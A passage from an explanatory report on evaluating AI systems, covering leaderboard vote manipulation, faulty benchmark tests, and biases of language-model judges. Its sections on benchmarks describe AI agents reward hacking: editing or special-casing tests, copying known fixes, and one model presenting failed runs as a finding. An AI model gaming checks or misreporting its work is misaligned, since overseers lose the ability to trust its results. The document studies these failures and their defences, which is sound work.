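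The critics did not repeat the human study, and its finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that standard RLHF produces such models. The programming result looks more reliable. About a third of its prompts were also cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in real products.

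### Voting leaderboards

Public leaderboards give outsiders a reason to manipulate human grades. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Each AI model *i* gets a score θᵢ, and the chance that it beats model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Close rankings can be fragile even if nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes that most influenced the result. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, changed which model ranked first. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert graders and carefully written prompts, were harder to change. Rankings based on an LLM judge's votes were not consistently more or less fragile than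 those based on human votes.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates what an attack on such a leaderboard would take. The attacker learns to recognise the target model's answers, then votes for that model whenever it appears. The researchers could recognise most models' answers with over 95% accuracy, and they simulated the attack on a log of about 1.7 million real votes. They count every prompt the attacker submits as an interaction, even if the target doesn't appear and the attacker doesn't vote.

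| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting in matches between other models, because each model's score depends on the strength of its opponents. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), 20,000 votes moved a model up about four places on average when the attacker voted only in that model's matches, and about ten when the attacker voted in any match.

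The newest study covers more than dishonest votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three classes of attack on about 100,000 public votes for 55 models:

- Strategic voting, which includes false votes on unrelated models, moved a model up by as many as 20 places.
- Strategic prompting concentrates on subjects or languages where the target does well. It gained up to 15 places, and every vote can be honest.
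- Strategic nomination adds copies of a model that the target beats more reliably than its rivals do. It also gained up to 15 places, and combined with strategic prompting it gained up to 45.

Most gains were smaller than these maximums. Moving up two or three places took under 2,000 strategic votes, or 2% of the total. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, so the same move might take around 100,000 there. Specialised leaderboards with about 100,000 votes are easier to manipulate. Nobody tried these attacks on the live site, and the voting results assume that the attacker can identify the models.

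#### Submitting many versions

A developer can also improve its ranking without manipulating votes, by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Part of the benefit of submitting several versions and keeping the best score is luck. If *N* equally good versions each get a score with standard error *s*, the best score will on average exceed their true score by *c* × *s*, where *c* is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model and got scores of 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard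 error of about 11. With that standard error, the best of ten identical versions would on average score about 17 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22.

The paper's simulations give larger but inconsistent gains, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 for twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. LMArena also correctly notes that the scores of the identical copies overlap within their margins of error, but a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

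New votes remove the luck but not the effect of choosing the version that voters like best. The operators, quoted in The Decoder, say it is good if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Whether that is good depends on what voters reward. If they reward confidence over accuracy, as Hosking's crowd workers did, choosing by votes will favour models that sound confident.

#### Countermeasures

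Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard when the 2025 attack study appeared. The study estimates that learning to recognise a model has a one-off cost of about $440, so most defences aim to make accounts and votes expensive. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on voting speed, and was adding logins and further bot checks. The researchers could also use voting patterns to detect attackers who voted at random on other models, but not those who copied the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed the copiers but made the leaderboard less accurate. None of these defences stops a well-funded attacker who hires many real people.

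Bot checks don't help against honest votes on slanted prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight. They also tested giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models, as a defense against strategic nomination. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer could test privately. Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions privately and withdraw them. Scores from private tests now count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and the site publishes a list of retired models. The new votes can correct lucky scores from private testing, but developers still choose which version to release.

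### What human graders still offer

Human graders can use context that nobody wrote into the task, as METR's maintainers did when they reviewed patches for their own projects. But using context takes time. Wen's readers had the full passage but only three minutes, and reading its roughly 5,000 tokens would take about 15 minutes.

People also make different mistakes from LLMs. In Nahum's data, the LLMs and the published labels disagreed on 18 to 39% of the examples in each dataset, and each was right in about half of those cases. Comparing the two therefore exposes errors that either would miss alone, and human labels are useful for correcting an LLM judge for the same reason. This advantage shrinks when crowd workers copy their answers from an LLM. It may also shrink when the same arguments mislead both people and reward models, as seems to have happened in Wen's experiment.

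Finally, a person can notice a trick that no rubric anticipated. While repeating Wen's training, Chandna and colleagues saw that their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, which led them to the missing passages. Wen and colleagues had not known about the pattern, and someone grading one answer at a time would have had little chance of seeing it. Catching such tricks requires comparing many outputs and having time to investigate anything odd, which most paid grading doesn't allow.

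## How do scripted checks fail, and can they be gamed?

A scripted check applies the same rule to every output, so neither a confident tone nor fatigue affects its results. It errs where the rule differs from what its author wanted, and it repeats the error on every output of that kind. The potential for such errors depends on how much of the task the rule covers.

### What a pass establishes

The simplest scripted check is a string match, which passes an output that equals or contains the expected text, sometimes ignoring differences in spacing, capitalization or rounding. A pass shows that the expected answer appears in the part of the output that was checked. It doesn't show whether the system worked the answer out, guessed it or found it somewhere.

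Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A pass shows that the program behaved as expected on those inputs, but not that it would on others or that the code is well written. In many benchmarks, the tests also run in the environment where the agent worked, so a pass strictly shows only that the test program reported success, which the agent might have caused by tampering with the tests.

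A state check inspects the system that an agent worked on. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the check looks for a reservation in the database. A pass shows that the inspected records had the expected values at the end. If the agent also cancelled someone else's flight, a script that looks only for the new reservation would still pass the agent.

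A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions. The proof covers every case the statement covers, whereas a test suite checks only a sample.

### Correct work that fails

A script can reject a correct answer because it doesn't recognise the form, as the CORE-Bench check did with 96.12. Formulas are especially hard to check, because one expression has many equivalent forms and people use different symbols. For the 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the AI agents a value for each quantity, including some irrelevant ones, and asked for numbers that would be hard to guess. They didn't use an LLM judge to translate formulas into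 a standard form because they expected it to add errors of its own.

A script can mark a correct numerical answer wrong if the answer key contains a mistake. On a set of 50 problems contributed by physicists, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several more than it really had. The researchers consulted the physicists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions to those problems. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected key. It finished with 49 out of 50, and each uncorrected error would have lowered its score by two percentage points. Two prompts also did not specify a convention, so the researchers widened the key to accept the choices that agents had made.

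Reviews like this usually start from outputs that a check rejected, so they find wrong rejections more easily than wrong acceptances. An answer that repeats a mistake in the answer key passes, so reviewers have no reason to look at it again.

Unit tests reject correct work for a different reason. Developers usually write them to confirm one particular fix, and benchmark designers then apply them to every possible fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

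- In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the implementation that the description never mentioned. In one case, they imported a function by name, so a working fix that used another name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One task described a single bug, while its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

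OpenAI picked tasks that its model struggled with, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are 16% of the 500, even if all the others are sound. METR found fewer wrong rejections when maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two studies measure different things, because a task with faulty tests can still receive patches that deserve to fail.

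OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores partly because of these tests and partly because models had been trained on the answers. Every frontier model that it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. This makes the faulty tests worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that the tests require and pass where an equally able model fails.

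OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. Of the 731 public tasks, a review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 as broken, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, only 72.6% of the benchmark is sound, so the top model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the total. Either the tests were too loose or the model found details missing from the tasks somewhere else. A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), has since appeared.

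State checks can reject good work when an agent finds a solution that the designer did not foresee. On a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the one the check expected. The benchmark counted the run as a failure. An airline might well do the same. The designer had decided in advance whose interests counted, and the score doesn't show that decision.

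Other cases are plain mistakes. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. METR found that in some of its own tasks it had told agents to reach a certain score but passed only those that exceeded it, which penalised models for following the instructions. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit of five computer-use benchmarks in which 15.3% of 150 sampled failure verdicts were wrong. The audit did not examine passes.

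### Bad work that passes

The most common cause of false acceptance is a test suite that checks too little. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro judged this the main fault in 9.4% of its tasks, while the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. The gap suggests that thin tests are harder to spot than overly strict ones, since they don't produce the puzzling failures that strict tests do.

METR compared test results with maintainers' judgments of 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models and covered 95 tasks in three projects. On average, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was 24 percentage points below the test score after METR scaled the results by the share of human fixes that the maintainers had accepted. Without that adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

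Poor style, which tests don't try to measure, explains only part of the gap. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better prompting might close part of the gap. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Weak evidence suggests that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is no longer significant when METR includes only the models that were the best available when released.

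The tasks were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines. In an earlier comparison, from 2025, METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks where the human fixes averaged over 500 lines. The two studies used different reviewers and tasks, so their results don't show how the gap varies with the size of the fix.

State checks can also test too little. On some tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, an empty response passes, presumably because the right outcome is an unchanged database. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* points out that earlier audits had not looked for successful runs that also changed data outside the task. One remedy, used by the benchmark Agent-Diff, is to compare the whole system before and after each run and fail any run with a change that isn't on the expected list. This stricter rule will also fail some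 runs for harmless changes unless the designer has anticipated all of them.

Many grading scripts accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading script for each task. The auditors ran trial answers through the scripts and found such errors in 27 tasks, about a third.

### Passing without doing the task

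The errors described so far are accidental, but an agent can also pass a check by exploiting it or by finding the answer instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in 2025 that, for the purposes of measurement, whether this is cheating depends on what the evaluator intended. Even if the model broke no explicit rule, its score doesn't measure what the evaluator wanted to measure.

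Deliberate attacks show how far scripted checks can be gamed. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to inspect a benchmark and then build an attack on it. BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The most damaging flaws were an environment shared by agent and grader, and graders that relied on results the agent's code could alter. Others included answers the agent could access and loose text matching. Most flaws affected either one task or the entire benchmark, and a single benchmark-wide flaw is enough to invalidate the score.

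BenchJack could read the benchmarks' code, but in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models saw only the task descriptions and were told to look for shortcuts. They passed 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%) without doing them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 409 of 1,860 (22%). Both papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, so they seem to differ mainly in how they count overlapping tasks.

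Agents also take shortcuts when nobody asks them to. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering tests so that they contradicted the task description. The instructions told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the model had cheated. When one expected value in the tests was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench and 2.9% of the short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected result. Because the altered tasks had no honest solution, these rates don't show how often models cheat on ordinary work.

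Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked at ordinary benchmark tasks instead. LLM judges read the records of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They recorded a violation only if they found evidence of a specific shortcut, of intent, and of an effect on the grade. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand, and the judges matched all 31 labels on which the two agreed. The rates on SWE-Bench Pro were the highest:

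| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts toward these rates if any passing attempt contained a violation. The rates fell recently mostly because agents stopped copying the known fix from the project's stored history. Luo and colleagues don't credit this to better-behaved models, because access to the history and the internet differed between runs and they did not control for it. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, the reported rates were between 0% and 13%. The opportunities for violations that a benchmark leaves open therefore matter at least as much as the model.

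A model that copies many fixes may still be able to pass most of the same tasks without copying. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro for the coding company Cursor. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. Those runs accounted for about 55 points of the original 87.1% score, but the score fell only 14 points, to 73.0%, when Cursor removed the repository history and restricted internet access. So the model could pass roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some fixes from training. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Comparing models on the original scores would have been misleading, because access to the answers helped some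 much more than others.

### Remedies and their measured effect

The easiest remedy is to test the check itself. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes, which catches tests that nobody could satisfy. It also considers a task probably broken if a frontier model never passes it in many attempts. These steps reduce false rejections but do little to prevent gaming. For that, designers have mostly tried to remove the opportunity or the temptation to cheat. The table gives the share of attempts or tasks that models passed illegitimately.

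| Study | Remedy | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | Stricter instructions | GPT-5, programming puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Option to stop and report a fault | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Zhong, Segal and colleagues | Automated repair | KernelBench, known attacks | 62% | 0% |
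| Zhong, Segal and colleagues | Automated repair | Terminal-Bench, known attacks | 50% | 39% |
| Zhong, Segal and colleagues | Automated repair | Terminal-Bench, attacker without hints | 39% | 17% |

Instructions are easy to change, but their effect depends on the model and the task. Giving OpenAI's o3 the option to stop cut its cheating from 49% to 12%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The option also lets an honest model respond usefully to a broken task. Neither instructions nor the option to stop helps against deliberate cheating by a model or a person.

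In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, because a model can't tailor its code to a test it has never seen. It also lowered honest performance on the original tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still write code that recognised them.

Hidden tests are less useful for detecting cheating afterwards. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which agents can easily game programming tests, found that hidden tests did very little to improve detection, while an LLM judge that read the agent's work was highly effective in clear cases. In *ImpossibleBench*, similar monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

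#### Isolation

Isolation means keeping the agent away from the grader and the answers. Models at Scale AI looked up benchmark answers online, and NIST reports that blocking a site that hosted many of those answers lowered performance by about 15%. Cursor's restricted setup is another example of isolation.

Blocking one shortcut may achieve little, because the same answer is often available by another route. Luo and colleagues repaired one SWE-Bench Pro task to block the original shortcut, but in new runs, one of seven attempts found the protected material in a second place. After they removed that copy, no attempt reached it. They conclude that repeating the old attack is not enough to test a repair, and that fresh agents should attempt the repaired task. New runs also show whether the task can still be solved honestly. On a robotics task that three models had passed by downloading the answer,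 only one of nine new attempts succeeded once the network was blocked.

BenchJack's patches failed in the same way. One round of patches stopped almost all of the original attacks, but new attacks undid much of the benefit. Only four of the benchmarks ended up with less than half their original share of vulnerable tasks, and those four already kept the agent and grader mostly apart. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were vulnerable, and two of the four benchmarks had no vulnerable tasks. Wang and colleagues think a benchmark needs a new design if its agent and grader share a process.

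#### Searching for faults before training

A fault in a check does more harm once a model is trained on the check's results. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a model at the AI company Poolside whose SWE-Bench Pro score rose by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%, because the tasks still contained the projects' history. Developers can look for such faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does so by fuzzing, a standard method of finding software bugs in which a program tries large numbers of varied inputs. It fuzzes the grading script to find wrong outputs that the script rewards.

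The automated repair in the table, by Zhong, Segal and colleagues, uses one LLM agent to attack the check and another to repair it. A third agent then attempts the task honestly, and the repair is kept only if that attempt passes. The attacking agent can read the check's code, which helps a weak model find faults that a stronger model might find without seeing the code. On KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, a loop run entirely on Gemini 3 Flash reduced the attack success rate of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to 0%.

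KernelBench is a favourable case because all its tasks share one grading program, so every repair protects all of them. Terminal-Bench tasks have separate checks with separate faults, and 39% of known attacks still worked there. The final attackers also could not read the repaired checks, so the 0% does not show that the repairs would stop an adaptive attacker who can. Repairs can also reject valid code. On KernelBench, the researchers replaced the honest agent with a single reference solution to save money, and nobody noticed at the time that the loop had blocked a legitimate way of writing the code.

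### Proof checkers under heavy search

Proof checkers are much more reliable than test suites. A test suite checks only a sample of a program's behaviour, so a wrong program can pass by being right on that sample, whereas a formal proof leaves no cases untested. If the checker works correctly and runs where the prover can't alter it, a pass after a million failed attempts is as trustworthy as a pass on the first. In the terms used earlier, the set *E* of outputs that the grader misjudges is close to empty, so an attacker has almost nothing to find. Lean keeps the part that verifies proofs small, which makes a serious bug there less likely. A reader should also confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own.

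This strength became important in 2026, when AI agents began to solve famous problems. Chandra and colleagues list two. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down when the fluid starts out moving smoothly. In September, OpenAI published a proof that they can, together with a formal version. The other, the "dying percolation conjecture", concerns random networks on a grid at the point where an infinite connected cluster is about to form. Its proof has a version in Lean. In some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training, which would be a good reason to doubt an ordinary written proof but not one that a proof checker has verified.

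A string match on the same kind of work shows far less. *TheoPhysEval* grades only final answers, so an agent could in principle reach the right number by a faulty derivation. The benchmark reduces that risk by using answers that are hard to guess. Using a proof checker on most of the problems would have required first translating the physics into formal mathematics, which is often harder than finding the answer.

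The formal statement may still differ from what its author meant. Suppose someone formalized the Navier–Stokes problem but forgot to require that the fluid starts out moving smoothly. Lean would then accept a correct proof of a much easier theorem. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything can be proved from them. A model that searches hard for a proof may well find such a mistake, since exploiting it is the quickest way to pass. Lean can't detect the mistake, because the proof is valid for the statement as written.

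Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on. These are usually much shorter than the proof, and they stay the same however many proofs a model submits. Checking a test suite instead means working out which wrong programs would pass, and that list can grow with every new model.

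## How accurate is a single language-model judge on ordinary outputs?

No proof checker or test suite can grade an essay, a piece of medical advice or a research plan. Before 2023, developers who wanted to score such text automatically mostly counted the words it shared with a human-written example, using measures such as BLEU and ROUGE. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that these measures often miss coherence, accuracy and relevance. Zheng and colleagues (2023) had a strong language model judge the text instead. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other on MT-Bench, their set of conversation prompts. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and whether the finding holds for its successors depends on the task.

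### From prompt to verdict

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical prompt for pairwise comparison, which tells the model to choose impartially between two assistants' answers based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model has to compare the answers, explain its choice briefly and end with a letter in square brackets for the first answer, the second or a tie. A short script then reads the letter.

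The judge writes its explanation before its verdict because a language model writes one token at a time, so the verdict can draw on the explanation. If the verdict came first, the explanation could only justify it. Some developers ask for a probability instead of a letter, which shows how close the decision was. Developers also need a rule for replies with no readable verdict, since dropping those cases can skew the results.

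The same prompt instructs the model to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. But it also instructs the model to judge the answers on depth and detail, which longer answers tend to have more of, so the instructions partly conflict.

A detailed rubric can reduce this kind of ambiguity, though judges don't always follow one. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a judge looked for communication skills in job advertisements. The rubric said that a single mention of mentoring counted only if the advertisement elaborated on it or gave other signs of communication. The judge sometimes applied such rules inconsistently, even after careful work on the prompt. The study recommends having people check borderline cases.

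### Agreement with people

How often a judge agrees with people means little unless we also know how often people agree with each other. The GDPval and HealthBench benchmarks, discussed earlier, report both figures, as does *TASTE*, a test of research judgment by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026).

| Task | Judge | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing professional work | Experimental grader, 2025 | 66% | 71% |
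| Checking health answers against criteria | Gemma-4-31B, 2026 | 0.698 (F1) | 0.672 (F1) |
| Choosing between research proposals | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 60% | 77% |

The judge matches people when it checks specific criteria that a physician wrote, and falls furthest behind them when it decides which research idea is better. RAND also used tasks with written rubrics, and found that GPT-4.1's scores were at least as close to experts' scores as nonexperts' scores were. Dialogue quality is more open-ended, and *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4 and people agreed on it only 65.74% of the time.

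Agreement is also different from accuracy. Suppose each comparison has one right answer, experts find it with probability *h*, the judge finds it with probability *j*, and all of them err independently. Then

two experts agree with probability *h*² + (1 − *h*)²

the judge and an expert agree with probability *hj* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *j*)

For GDPval, 71% agreement between experts gives an expert accuracy (*h*) of about 0.82, and 66% agreement between experts and the judge gives a judge accuracy (*j*) of about 0.75. The five-point gap in agreement would therefore be a gap of almost eight points in accuracy.

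But the errors are probably not independent. If people and judges both reward long, confident answers, they will agree on some wrong verdicts, and the judge will look more accurate than it is. Training a judge on human ratings makes this more likely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* notes that such a judge inherits the raters' biases.

Developers typically collect several human ratings per output, reduce them to one label and choose the judge that matches the most labels. When a question has no single right answer, this can lead them to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that judges chosen with existing validation methods can perform as much as 34% worse than those chosen with alternative methods.

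An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten raters are unanimous on ten outputs and split six to four on another ten. Judge X matches the majority on every split output but gets two of the unanimous ones wrong. Y gets every unanimous output right but sides with the minority on four of the split ones. X matches 18 of the 20 majority labels and Y only 16. But Y agrees with the average rater on 76% of outputs and X on 70%, because siding with four of the ten raters instead of six lowers average agreement much less than contradicting all ten.

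An overall agreement rate can also hide large differences between types of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly across the outputs it grades. Position, length and self-preference biases are especially well known.

### Position bias

Swapping the two outputs and asking the judge again isolates position bias, because the quality of the outputs stays the same. On *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues found that swapping two research proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

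The usual correction for position bias is to run the judge on both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge gives proposal A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 45% when it comes second. The average is 57.5%, so A wins narrowly. If coming first adds the same amount in both runs, here 12.5 points, averaging removes the bias completely. A judge that returns only a letter would pick a different winner each time, and developers usually count that as a tie.

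Averaging over both orders removes a judge's bias towards one position, but it doesn't help the judge tell which output is better. Baig and colleagues averaged this way, and the models whose preferences changed most when the order was swapped still tended to score worst. Those models may have had little basis other than position for choosing.

Having a judge compare two options in both orders shows which of its verdicts to distrust. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) does this with 80 pairs of possible follow-up projects from 19 machine-learning papers. It separates cases where a model sides with the paper's authors, consistently disagrees with them, or changes its choice when the order changes. With only one order, an unstable choice would look like agreement or disagreement, depending on which option came first.

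The correction doubles the number of calls. Scoring each output separately avoids the problem, and it only slightly reduced accuracy for the best model on *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5. The model matched the researchers' preferences 58% of the time when it scored one proposal at a time, compared with 60% when it saw both.

### Length bias

Length bias is harder to isolate because longer answers are sometimes better. The cleanest test is to pad an answer with repetition that adds no information, so that any rise in its score is bias. Comparing the judge's choices with people's is a weaker test because people may favour length too.

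There are few recent figures for the effect of length alone. Tripathi and colleagues found that distracting features changed far fewer absolute scores than pairwise preferences, so scoring answers separately may also help against padding.

Telling the judge to ignore length, as the prompt in *TrustJudge* does, costs nothing, but a developer still has to test whether it works. Another option is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. A simple model of the judge's choices adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula used for leaderboards:

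ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = θᵢ − θⱼ + β ln(*L*ᵢ / *L*ⱼ)

Here *P* is the probability that the judge prefers model *i*'s answer to model *j*'s, θ is a model's quality, *L* is the length of its answer, and β is the strength of the length bias. Suppose a padding test shows that when one of two equally good answers is twice as long as the other, the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. Then β ≈ 0.58. If a model writes answers twice as long as its rival's and wins 65% of comparisons, removing the length term reduces its win rate to about 55%.

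This correction works well if β comes from a padding test. If an analyst estimates β from ordinary answers, it also includes any real advantage that longer answers have, such as covering more of the question, so the correction penalises models for being thorough.

### Self-preference

Many judges give high marks to their own outputs, but this alone doesn't show bias, because a strong model's answers may be better. If a model picks its own answers in 70% of comparisons and independent experts pick them in 62%, only the eight-point difference needs another explanation.

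A fair test of self-preference therefore needs ground truth from someone other than the judge. One approach is to take only the pairs in which experts prefer the other model's answer and measure how often the judge picks its own. Unrelated judges should grade the same pairs, because some pairs will be hard for any judge. The judge shows self-preference if it chooses its own inferior answers more often than the unrelated judges choose them.

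Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability does not reduce a model's preference for its own outputs and can make it stronger.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on professional tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to human work that people had judged better, so quality probably doesn't explain the preference.

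Taste might explain part of it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a graphic that Claude Fable 5.1 made in an earlier round of the same project, after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. It was cluttered, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart. Epoch's staff may favour their house style, and some outsiders might like the fuller chart. But Epoch had asked for its own style, so a judge that preferred the cluttered version would still be wrong for this task.

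The standard correction is to use a judge from a different provider. Removing the models' names helps less, because most models' answers can be recognised without them, as the simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena showed. Changing provider is not a complete solution. Tech Times mentions preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on text that it or a related model wrote.

### Tasks that the judge cannot do

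Self-preference can arise even if a judge doesn't recognise its own writing, because a model that makes a mistake when answering a question is likely to make the same mistake when grading the answer.

Suppose a judge grades an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results. It solves a share *s* of the problems correctly. When it is wrong, it has a probability *m* of making the same mistake as the wrong answer in front of it. If its errors are otherwise unrelated to those of the model it grades, then

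false rejection rate = 1 − *s*

false acceptance rate = (1 − *s*) × *m*

With *s* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.5, the judge rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 15% of wrong ones. If it grades its own answers and always solves a problem the same way, it will accept all its wrong answers, because each matches its new solution.

Real judges don't always need to be able to solve the problem they are grading. Checking that an essay has a conclusion is much easier than writing a good one, and a rubric can break a hard judgment into easier checks. Judges are least reliable when only someone who could have avoided a fault would notice it. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget for a pilot experiment too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge prone to the same mistake would probably accept that finding.

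Evidence from a Polish legal exam fits this account. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, while the examiners expected more than 90%. When another LLM graded the models' work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. The study does not prove the account, because it did not test whether weak legal knowledge caused the grading errors. All these models are also now old.

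### What a reference answer changes

Giving the judge a reference answer makes its accuracy depend much less on its own ability, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing rather than solve the problem.

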